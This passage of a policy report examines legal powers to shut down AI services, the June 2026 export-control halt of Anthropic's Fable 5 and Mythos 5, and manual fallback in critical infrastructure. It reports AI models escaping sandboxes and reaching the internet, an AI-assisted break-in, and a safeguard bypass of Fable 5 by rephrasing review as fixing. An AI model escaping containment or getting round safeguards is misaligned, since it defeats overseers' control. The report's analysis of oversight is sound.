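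The bill also covers only companies that sell access to the technology in question, and the research model mainly responsible had no outside customers. If "technology" means a particular model, the bill would not have covered OpenAI for this model. That reading would also exempt every new commercial model for a while, because the revenue test looks at the previous calendar year. A model released in March would have no qualifying revenue until the following January. The department could avoid both problems by treating all of a company's models as one technology, which its power to update the definitions may allow. It might also have been able to rely on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI did sell, in the attack.

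Even if the bill had clearly applied, an order would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because officials would not have known which company to order until the intrusion was over. If the deadline ran from the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to its own agents, the company's report to the department would have been due on 3 August, five days after it shut down the last known version of the model.

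An order could have helped with the slower work of containment. Between 20 and 29 July, the department could have told OpenAI to stop all the related models at once and sent inspectors to check. The power would have mattered far more if OpenAI had refused to act.

### Britain's last-resort clause

The blunter British proposal began as UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), or new clause 12. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it with 11 co-sponsors, two of them Conservatives, and it was backed by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one. The powers would not have existed until ministers made those regulations.

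To use this power, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. Ministers could therefore act before a catastrophe happened, but only after an AI system had helped to compromise a network.

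A direction under the clause could order only a shutdown. Wider powers to take whatever action was necessary to control the risk would apply only when the minister suspected an operator of breaking the rules on preparation. The minister would not have to consider who else depended on the data centre. One building may hold patient records and payroll systems as well as AI models, so closing it could do more harm than stopping the AI service alone.

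The clause requires more preparation than the US bill. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey a direction, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another one before they could reopen. The US bill requires no drills, and the department would check a company's shutdown controls only after ordering the company to use them.

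The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Sobel told MPs on 16 June that any operator served with a direction could immediately apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the direction or award compensation. But the wording attaches that right to the powers for dealing with suspected breaches of the preparation rules, not to the shutdown direction. An operator could presumably still ask for ordinary judicial review, but the sponsors needed to redraft the clause if they wanted a quick and certain route to court.

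Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, thought the Bill already gave the government enough power. It lets the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations when the compromise of their systems, or the threat of it, creates a risk to national security. He told MPs that such a direction could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. This is more precise than closing a data centre, but it applies to the organisation using the model, so the government could cut a water company off from a dangerous model while the model went on serving everyone else. It is less clear that ministers could use the power if an AI system in a British data centre were attacking other people's networks while the data centre's own systems were in good order.

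Sobel did not ask for a vote on the clause, so the Commons never decided for or against it. Narayan agreed to meet him. Valerie Vaz MP's account of the day, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), lists votes on three other amendments. MPs rejected all three and then passed the Bill without a division.

UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by late August the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had tabled a revised version of the clause in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. It places duties on AI providers as well as data centres, and sets a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to meet the preparation rules. The clause itself does not make it an offence to disobey a shutdown direction. The new subsection on sentences also changed the numbering, so the duty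 to give an operator written notice now refers to the prison terms instead of the minister's powers, an error peers could easily correct.

Clement-Jones also proposed a more gradual power for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute could set safety standards for the most advanced systems, inspect them, and require a company to restrict or suspend one that failed to meet the standards. It could do so only where the system posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. A restriction could include slowing a system, which the last-resort clause does not provide for.

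The government resisted the last-resort clause in the Lords as well. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports its response as "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) starts at clause 37, and the proposed clause would follow clause 29, so peers had probably dealt with it by early September. Grand Committee does not hold votes, so the government's opposition was enough to keep the clause out at that stage. Its sponsors can bring it back later in the Bill's passage.

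In October the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help officials find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government will also consult the industry and make further regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspection could help officials decide whether an emergency order was justified, but it would not by itself stop a service.

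### What the EU and China can already do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a product-safety law, and most of its powers work slowly. It gives the most immediate power, a stop function, to the people who operate an AI system. Article 14, which does not apply yet, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The safe state is important for physical equipment, since freezing a valve halfway could be worse than letting it close. The button stops only that system, and the general model behind it may go on serving other customers.

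Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. They generally have up to 15 days, as in the US bill, but only ten if somebody has died and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Under Article 79, the authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system within 15 working days at most. Recall can include disabling a system customers already have.

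The European Commission has its own powers over general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows it to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A restriction might include throttling, though the Act does not mention it.

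These powers are better suited to a model that officials have come to regard as unsafe over several weeks than to an attack in progress. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue, and must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, although it can skip this step in urgent cases. Like the US bill, the Act also has difficulty covering research models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research before putting them on the market, so the Commission probably could not have acted against the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

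In China, AI falls under the general emergency framework, and since 2025 the national emergency plan has listed AI safety alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Under ordinary regulation, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI also let regulators order a provider to suspend its service after a serious violation, or if it refuses to correct a lesser one. Providers must restrict or cut off users who break the law. During a major security incident, the Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council to approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area. These limits could cut people off from an AI service without the provider's help, but also from much else that they do online.

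General powers of this kind save time because officials do not first have to decide whether an event meets a statutory definition of an AI incident. But companies and their customers can learn less from the rules about when an order might come, and they have less to cite if they want to argue that one was unlawful.

### The dispute over government shutdown powers

Ministers with the power to stop a service that millions of people use could also use it to punish a company or cut off a source of information. Sobel replied that ministers could use his clause only in catastrophic cases, in line with the high-impact threshold of the national risk register, and would have to answer to Parliament and the High Court. He cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent for strong emergency powers, but that Act has tighter limits than his clause. Emergency regulations under the Act lapse after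 30 days at most, and sooner if either House fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them. A shutdown direction under Sobel's clause would need a report and a debate but not Parliament's approval, and would have no expiry date.

The US bill limits the official's power by requiring that an order be proportionate, having the official consult two other officials, and allowing a challenge in court. These limits are real, but the same official also decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the first appeal. Adding an expiry date to orders would be an easy way to improve both proposals. If the danger had not passed, the official could renew the order and give new reasons.

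Neither proposal would replace powers governments already have, such as export controls. The sponsors can therefore fairly argue that a government that feels threatened may well find some way to stop a service, and that a dedicated law could at least require the government to warn users and keep the response proportionate.

Some critics object that a kill switch would be less effective than promised. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. The objection is partly right, because closing a British data centre would not stop copies of a model elsewhere. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, makes a narrower case for the power in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, arguing that it would help when attackers misuse data centres in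 Britain or when somebody is developing a dangerously capable system there. A domestic switch makes sense for those cases, but there is a risk that ministers or the public will come to treat it as protection in all other cases too.

Sobel also argued that the power would be cheap, requiring only a small initial investment to install the switch at a handful of data centres, some of which already had the equipment. He compared this with the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals. That attack cost at least £32.7 million and disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments, but it was an ordinary cyberattack that a power to shut down AI systems would not have stopped. His estimate also leaves out the cost of using the switch, which would fall mostly on the data centre's customers.

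Officials may also be too slow. They would have to learn of an incident, establish that AI was involved, find the right company and take legal advice, while the company could block an account in seconds. The drills and secure lines in the British clause would shorten the time between the minister's decision and the shutdown, but most of the delay is likely to come earlier. Government departments can also be reorganised at a bad time. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes that the department that proposed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill no longer exists and that another has taken over the Bill. For fast incidents, it makes more sense to require companies to act when thresholds agreed in advance are reached, and to keep government orders for companies that fail to do so.

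National borders are the hardest problem for Britain. Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of the UK's public cloud market, according to competition regulator figures an MP cited in debate (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A minister could close their data centres in Britain, but the companies might serve the same customers from another country. The Lords version of the clause would also place duties on AI providers wherever they are based, because it defines them by the number of people or the essential services they supply in the UK, but its prison terms would have little effect on executives who never came to Britain.

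The United States is better placed to slow or stop AI services, because the companies behind many of the most capable models have their headquarters there. An American order could stop a service in dozens of countries, and the US bill does not require officials to warn or consult those countries' governments. A British hospital that used the service would get notice only if the company found it practicable to give it.

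## What happened when AI services were halted?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product from the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority had led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) overlooks that case when it calls the 2026 shutdown the first time a government had blocked access to a live general-purpose model.

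Companies have also halted training or internal use of a model while their public services kept running. Such a pause mainly harms the company, so it is poor evidence of what customers would lose in a shutdown.

| Halt | What stopped | Who lost access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A public chatbot in one country | Users in Italy | About four weeks |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A public model | All customers | About two and a half weeks |
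| Mythos 5, June 2026 | A restricted model for security work | All approved organisations | Two weeks for about 100 US organisations, longer for others |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI's own staff | 11 days |
| Claude in Russia, from November 2026 | Accounts linked to Russia | Many Russian users | Continuing in December 2026 |

### The order of 12 June

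Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The security expert Katie Moussouris, cited in Forrester's *Total Recall*, says that the model refused to review code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

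Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. The letter took effect immediately and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence when the risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia is unacceptable.

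This tool is fast because few people have to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order against Anthropic had no interagency review. This let the government act three days after the release, but no other department had to check the evidence first.

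The two sides disagree about how dangerous the models were. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit them. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments happen at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

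Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had found minor flaws that were already known. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. It later reported that at least eight other models, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration.

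If Anthropic's tests are right, this technique gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests do not rule out a better technique, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, officials changed their minds within days over a finding that Anthropic considers trivial. Outsiders cannot judge whether they were right to do so without seeing the government's assessment.

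### Why did an order about foreign nationals stop everyone?

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The law firm Steptoe explains that this is why a restriction based on nationality led to the shutdown. Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because a Canadian working in Chicago would still have had access. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

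A payment card or internet address may suggest where a customer is, but neither shows citizenship. When a company's software sends requests on behalf of hundreds of employees, Anthropic may see only one account. Forrester adds that Anthropic would have had to ensure that the companies hosting or reselling its models, and those companies' customers, applied the same restriction.

The penalties also favoured a complete shutdown. Anthropic could face prosecution if it blocked too few people, whereas blocking too many would lose it some revenue and annoy its customers. With an order already in force on a Friday evening, switching off both models was the only way to be certain of complying.

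In a later case of selective blocking, the provider had more time. Anthropic tightened its rules on supported regions in mid-November 2026. CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reports an estimate by MWS AI, a Russian AI company, that about nine in ten active accounts of users in Russia faced some restriction, from an identity check to a full block. Fewer than 5% of those asked to verify their identity succeeded. The estimate relies on industry contacts, social media and a survey of paying users, so the exact share is uncertain.

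Intermediaries soon began paying people from countries such as Tajikistan, Armenia and Kazakhstan to pass the checks for Russian users. If Anthropic had used identity checks in June, it could probably have kept most American customers connected, but some foreign nationals would have got through in the same way. This workaround is not possible when a model is switched off at the server.

### Is using a model an export?

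The legal basis for the June order is doubtful. People who send questions to Fable 5 receive answers, but they never receive the model itself. According to Mayer Brown, the export control bureau's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, and this suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

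Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a defense the government might offer, that access to a model could amount to a gradual transfer of the technology. A foreign laboratory could send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this defense unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, since distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a program, but it suggests that the mere possibility of copying is not enough to make access an export.

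Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, as most companies would when facing criminal penalties. Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described these organisations as US bodies that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy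 its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were around 100 of them.

The letter solved the nationality problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. Under it, the model with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. That order makes sense if the main concern is who uses a model, because officials can vet 100 organisations but not the whole public. The annex was in effect an allowlist, though it came two weeks after the shutdown.

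On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic says the classifier it added before the relaunch blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

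These terms emerged from private negotiations. The first letter gave no details of the security concern, so on 12 June customers could not tell whether the halt would last days or months. A company that expects a model back on Monday might wait, but one that expects to lose it for six months should start rebuilding its software. In August a group of US senators complained about this uncertainty. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) accepts that the government may have had real security concerns, but warns that even a justified intervention can do wider harm if its standards are opaque or unpredictable.

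### What customers lost and what they used instead

Nobody seems to have measured what the June halt cost. Most of the evidence consists of court claims, political statements and analysts' opinions.

Legion made the most dramatic claim. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". This is hard to believe, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, Legion could still use Anthropic's other models, and its competitors had lost Fable 5 too. Legion also had reason to describe the damage in the strongest terms, since it was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, so it would have lost some access even under a perfectly targeted block.

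In Britain, the MP Al Carns wrote that researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*. Hospitals probably did not become dependent on it in three days of pilots. The UK's AI Security Institute was in the middle of evaluating both models, so the order, which was meant to reduce a security risk, interrupted some of the independent testing that might have shown how large that risk was.

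The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems may have lost the most. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Every week without the model could leave some flaws undiscovered, though these are hard to count. Some of these organisations probably had a partial substitute. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, notes that Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners in April, and that the order did not apply to Anthropic's other models.

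Developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models. The Next Web calls this a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. Forrester thinks most large companies had not yet built the model into their products and probably suffered little. Gartner agrees that the immediate impact was limited. Neither firm measured the impact, but their judgement is plausible because the model had launched only recently.

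Even so, switching models involves more than selecting a new one. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that some software automatically adopts the newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without deciding to. The company would first have to find every tool that called the model. It might then have to check whether its contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed the replacement. Gartner advises companies not to rely on the provider's automatic fallback for work that cannot tolerate lower quality or different behaviour. In some cases, it says, people may have to take over the work.

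The halt may reduce trust even after it ends. Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of depending on models that can disappear from the global market. Forrester advises against simply replacing an American model with a European or Chinese one, because that would exchange one government's control for another's. Russian companies have less choice. MWS AI says that more than half of its business contacts plan to use open Chinese models more over the next three months, though some Russian firms were already moving that way before Anthropic changed its rules.

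### Pauses in training and internal use

OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources into safety work. Separately that year, OpenAI paused a model designed for long tasks that it had deployed only internally. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

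OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training and also stopped its most capable models from using tools. OpenAI resumed training and internal inference on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Halting training delays future models, and customers may not notice for months. Halting internal inference is closer to losing a service, because the developer's own staff have to work without the model. But unlike hospital staff who lose a public model, they understand the system, know why it is unavailable and can talk to the people who decide when it returns.

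OpenAI used the September pause to look for weaknesses. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some found routes to the live internet through flaws previously unknown to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before restarting. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

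### What programmers and investors did without ChatGPT

Researchers have measured the effects of a few earlier interruptions. Italy's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April after making changes. Because the order came suddenly and affected only one country, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe.

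In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by tracking the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other countries. To estimate the ban's effect, they subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimated that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet restrictions also rose, which probably explains part of the recovery.

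Kreitmeir and Raschky's later, larger version of the study does not support a simple claim that losing the chatbot halves output. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used daily data on more than 36,000 users and measured the quality of their code as well as its quantity. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which were common in early 2023. Both versions of the study cover an early chatbot that people consulted by hand, not the agents that companies now build into their software.

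Investors are a useful comparison because stock exchanges record their trades minute by minute. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volumes fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had released news just before or during an outage. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of the news. The financial effect on investors is less clear, since someone who waits two hours to trade may lose money, save money or end up in the same position.

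*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (2025), by Xiaoyu Chu and colleagues, examines incident records for eight services from three providers. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to fix, and OpenAI was better at keeping a failure in one service from affecting its others. A backup model from the same provider may therefore fail too. In June, by contrast, Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 running.

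### Why would a longer halt cost more?

All these interruptions were short or left people with good alternatives. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 working days, but its customers could go back to the models they had used the week before its release. The same halt would be much more disruptive two years after a model's release, once companies had built the model into their products and stopped maintaining the alternatives.

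The length of an outage matters because work piles up. A hypothetical insurer handles 1,000 claims a day with AI and 400 without it. After a two-hour outage in an eight-hour day, it has a backlog of 150 claims. If it can handle an extra 100 a day once the AI returns, it catches up in a day and a half. After an outage of 12 working days, it has a backlog of 7,200 claims and needs another 72 working days to clear it. The backlog grows in proportion to the outage's length, but the harm may grow faster, because a family that can wait two days for a payment may not be able to wait three months.

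But people also adapt, which can lower the daily cost of a longer halt. The first days may be the worst, as the first Italian study suggests, and the insurer might improve its manual process or hire temporary staff. Multiplying the cost of the first day by the length of a halt could therefore overestimate the total. However, if users recover their productivity by getting around a ban on a dangerous model, they also bring back the danger that the halt was meant to prevent.

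Alternatives are also less useful when everybody needs them at once. Suppose three providers can each handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 80. If one stops, the other two can handle only 200 of the 240 requests, so one in six goes unanswered. A customer who switched providers during a small test would not have noticed this shortage. If a flaw shared by their models forced two providers to stop, the third could handle only 100 of the 240, and somebody would have to decide whose requests came first.

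## How does critical infrastructure switch to manual control?

When an AI service stops, operators can run their equipment at any of four levels, from automation without AI to turning valves by hand. A plant can run different equipment at different levels at the same time.

| Level | Who or what decides | Who or what moves the equipment | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional automation | Fixed rules in a controller | The controller | Sensors, controllers and sensible settings |
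| Control-room operation | People at screens | Controllers, on people's instructions | Sensors, controllers and the network between the control room and each site |
| Local control | People beside the equipment | Motors that people switch on at a panel | Power at the site, and phones or radios |
| Hand operation | People beside the equipment | People, using handwheels and levers, with records on paper | Equipment that people can move by hand |

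Each step toward manual control takes more people. Suppose a water company has 30 pumping stations, and two operators at a time can run them all from a control room. If the network to the stations fails and each station needs somebody day and night, the company has to fill 90 eight-hour shifts a day, or 630 a week. At five shifts per person, that takes 126 people. If each technician drove between three stations, the company would need only 42, but each station would be unattended most of the time.

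Capacity usually falls as well. People adjust equipment less often than an automatic controller does, so they leave wider safety margins and get less output from it. Some equipment, such as a large electric pump, can't be worked by hand at all, so a water company may have to rely on gravity, a diesel engine or the water already in its tanks.

An operator with reduced capacity has to choose which customers to serve. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), issued jointly with other countries' agencies as advice on disconnecting vital equipment during a cyberattack, recommends identifying critical customers beforehand, such as military sites and other essential services. The operator then sets a target for supplying the power or water those customers need.

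An operator that loses an AI service should normally fall back to conventional automation rather than manual control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners recommend failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to "traditional automation or manual". The two options differ greatly in cost, and conventional automation is available only if someone has kept the old controller and its settings. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also warns that some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to function. Buyers should find out whether these devices still work with the AI switched off.

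### When can a person replace the AI?

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts the electricity industry's uses of AI into detection, prediction, control and optimisation, and business tasks. For planning a switch to manual control, it is more useful to sort them by whether the AI advises a person, sets a target for a controller or acts directly on the equipment.

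AI systems that give advice are usually the easiest to replace. In an invented example from CISA's guidance, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If it stopped working, engineers would have time to inspect the generators themselves. Some advice is more urgent. California's grid operator is testing an assistant called Genie, which helps staff assess reports of equipment outages. Staff have traditionally read these reports themselves, often under time pressure. They could do so again, but they would most need Genie's help when reports were arriving quickly.

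A target, or set-point, is the value a controller tries to maintain, such as two milligrams of chlorine per litre of water. An AI service might choose new targets every 15 minutes to save electricity. An operator can choose them instead if there are not too many. With 200 targets, one operator would have to make a decision every four and a half seconds, so the operator would leave most of them at safe fixed values and accept a higher electricity bill.

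People are often too slow to control equipment directly. When a high-voltage line short-circuits, protection equipment typically detects the fault and disconnects the line in about a tenth of a second. A person needs longer than that just to react to a light they are expecting, and longer still to read an alarm and decide which line to disconnect.

Controlling a grid's frequency allows slightly more time. The frequency, 50 cycles a second in Europe, falls when power stations supply less electricity than customers use. Just after a power station fails, before anything responds, the speed of the fall is roughly:

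fall in frequency per second = normal frequency × power lost ÷ (2 × energy stored in spinning machines)

Batteries and power stations have to respond automatically to a sudden loss of supply because the grid's frequency can fall too fast for an operator to act. If a 50-hertz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines loses one gigawatt of supply, its frequency starts to fall by 0.25 hertz a second. If nothing responded and the grid began cutting off customers automatically at 48.8 hertz, it would reach that point in just under five seconds.

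The times below are typical orders of magnitude. They vary between systems.

| Task | Time available | Fallback if AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | Conventional protection equipment |
| Stopping a fall in frequency | Seconds | Automatic response from batteries and power stations |
| Rebalancing supply and demand afterwards | Minutes | Operators instructing power stations |
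| Choosing targets for pumps | Minutes to hours | Fixed settings or an operator's judgement |
| Forecasting tomorrow's demand | Hours | Older forecasting methods |
| Planning maintenance | Days to weeks | Inspections and fixed schedules |

How quickly an AI system has to act matters more than whether it acts directly. A technician with a crank may be able to replace a system that opens a reservoir gate over several hours, but only another automatic device can replace one that controls a grid's protection equipment. Stewart and colleagues suggest that actions with severe consequences, such as autonomous protection, may need hybrid designs that include a fallback. They also describe designs in which a neural network proposes an action and a simpler check, based on the physics of the grid, has to approve it. The check can reject a dangerous proposal much faster than a person could, but it protects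 only against the dangers its designers thought of.

### What do operators use AI for today?

Most documented uses of AI are advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator, describes systems that give control-room staff real-time information and recommendations. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) reports that when six grid operators from Australia, Europe and the United States compared their use of AI in September 2024, most were still exploring it. Stewart and colleagues found a year later that the industry was still cautious about letting AI optimise the grid autonomously.

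Entergy Louisiana, a power company, uses AI on data from its smart meters to predict which transformers will fail, and the system can also reroute power automatically. Stewart and colleagues relay a report that the system has prevented 536 outages. If the AI stopped, staff could still replace ageing transformers and reroute power themselves, but there would probably be more outages.

The effect of halting an AI service also depends on where the AI runs. Stewart and colleagues report that slower AI in the cloud tends to help with tasks such as planning the next day, while faster AI runs inside controllers and other devices on the grid. If a provider halted its cloud service, a power company with this arrangement would lose planning help but keep its fast functions. However, the provider may be unable to stop a faulty model inside one of those devices, so the power company needs its own off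 switch.

NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US energy laboratory, gives a simplified legal reason for keeping AI on site: North American grid security rules currently allow no cloud service. Smaller utilities face lighter regulation, and Stewart and colleagues say many of them have adopted cloud technology rapidly. These utilities may therefore be more exposed to a provider's shutdown than large grid operators, and they have less bargaining power to ask for a fallback.

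US hospitals have gone further. ASTP/ONC, the federal office for health technology, reports that 71% of them used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the most common use was predicting risks to inpatients, but that billing and scheduling were growing quickly. It also reports that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. These figures don't measure how much doctors and nurses rely on the tools.

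Water companies seem to use the least AI. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 survey of 49 large US utilities, found that 12 had used some form of AI, but none of the reported uses was a fully integrated, continuing part of operations. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) calls AI adoption "almost nonexistent" after a survey of 100 professionals, though that survey was about looking after pipes and equipment, not running treatment works. This may change soon. In a survey by the American Water Works Association, 56% of respondents expected generative AI to have some positive impact, and 49% had no policy on using AI.

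On this evidence, if AI services were halted today, staff would have to make more decisions with worse forecasts, but they would seldom have to operate valves by hand. However, these figures don't measure how much AI already controls equipment directly, and a sudden halt would be most dangerous where it does.

### Switching over a water works

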